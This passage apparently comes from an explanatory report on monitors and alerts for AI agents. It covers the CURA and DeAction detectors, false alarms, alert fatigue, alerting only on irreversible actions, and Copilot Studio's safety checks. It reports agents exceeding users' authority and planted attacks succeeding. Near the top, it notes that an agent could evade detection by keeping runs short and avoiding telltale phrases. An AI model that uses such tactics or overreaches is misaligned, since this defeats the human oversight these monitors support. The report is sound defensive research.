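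Failing a task is also different from exceeding the user's authority. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded it about as often in tasks they completed as in those they didn't, and CURA's threshold treats successful runs as normal whatever the agent did during them. Kumar and colleagues add that an agent trying to avoid detection could keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases.

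CURA's false alarm rate also tripled when Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model but kept the same alarm threshold. A product that changed models every few months would have to reset the threshold each time, or its users might suddenly see many more false alarms.

### When software receives the alarm

Neither study sent its alarms to people. DeAction explains the problem to the agent, which proposes another action. In live tests, it flagged 16% of steps, and the agent eventually replaced 78% of the flagged actions with acceptable ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the success rate of planted attacks fell from 60% to 6%, while success at ordinary tasks fell only from 42.9% to 40.7%. Across the live tests, checking took about seven of the 28 seconds that each step lasted.

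False alarms are less of a problem in this arrangement because the agent isn't subject to alert fatigue. A person alerted at one step in six would soon be back to something like step-by-step approval. Some of those alerts came from tests with planted attacks, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

Kumar and colleagues measured one harm of false alarms more directly. With the false alarm rate set at 10%, stopping the agent at every alarm would have cut the share of tasks it fully completed from 80.3% to 72.3%. Having a stronger AI model step in with a correction worked better. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks this way, the alarm fired in 38, and the agent completed 23 of the 70. With a stronger planner from the start, it also completed 23. This suggests that an alarm can direct limited attention to where it is useful, although the two arrangements also differed in other ways.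 A human supervisor might do better or worse than the stronger model.

### Alerting only on costly actions that cannot be undone

If people can respond properly to only a few alerts, a product could reserve alerts for actions that are expensive and can't be reversed. About 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, 800 of the 100,000 actions in the first example would appear irreversible.

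If the same detector alerted the user only to the 800 irreversible actions it might flag, and harmful actions were no more common among them than elsewhere, the user would get about 17 alerts instead of 2,087. Still only 4% would be real, because the restriction reduces true and false alerts by the same proportion. That share would be higher if irreversible actions were more often harmful. For example, if ten of the 100 harmful actions were among the 800, the user would get about 25 alerts, and 36% would be real.

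Because the detector would cover so few actions, the developer could also make it more sensitive. Even if it wrongly flagged 10% of the safe irreversible actions, it would produce only about 80 false alerts in 100,000 actions. This would be a reasonable trade, since failing to catch a database deletion does much more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

The browser data give the proposal some support. Malware warnings are rare, nearly always correct and about something serious, and between 77% and 93% of people obeyed them. But leaving a suspicious website is usually only a minor inconvenience, while refusing an agent's action may delay work that the user wants done.

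The proposal also leaves most harmful actions without an alert, 90 of the 100 in the more favourable example. Users would have to find and reverse those actions afterwards, and some may go unnoticed until they are no longer easy to reverse. Users might also forget that the alerts cover only irreversible actions, and assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears. It can also be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Software can recognise a command that permanently deletes files, but whether an email can do lasting damage depends on what it contains and who receives it.

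None of the above experiments with users of agents tested this rule. Yan's comes closest, because automated review chose which actions one group saw, though not for being irreversible. That group still approved nearly half of the overreach, and false alarms can't be the main reason, since most of its prompts were about real overreach. A proper test would alert one group to all suspicious actions and another only to the irreversible ones, run for enough weeks for users to get used to the alerts, and compare the harm that remained in each group.

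Companies are already building alerts into their agent products. Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, describes safety checks meant to prompt human review before "potentially irreversible or unpermitted actions". The checks currently look for malicious instructions on the agent's screen. When a check finds some, the agent pauses and a reviewer gets an email and chooses whether to continue. If nobody answers in time, the run ends. Microsoft warns that the checks can miss things and interrupt harmless work, but it gives no rates for either and reports no test with users.

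The reviewer may also have little to judge by. The screenshot in a request might not show the suspicious material, because something earlier in the run can trigger the check. To investigate, the reviewer has to copy an ID from the email and look up the run in Copilot Studio. Only the person who started the run can see its details there, so a colleague who receives the same email may have to answer yes or no without seeing them.
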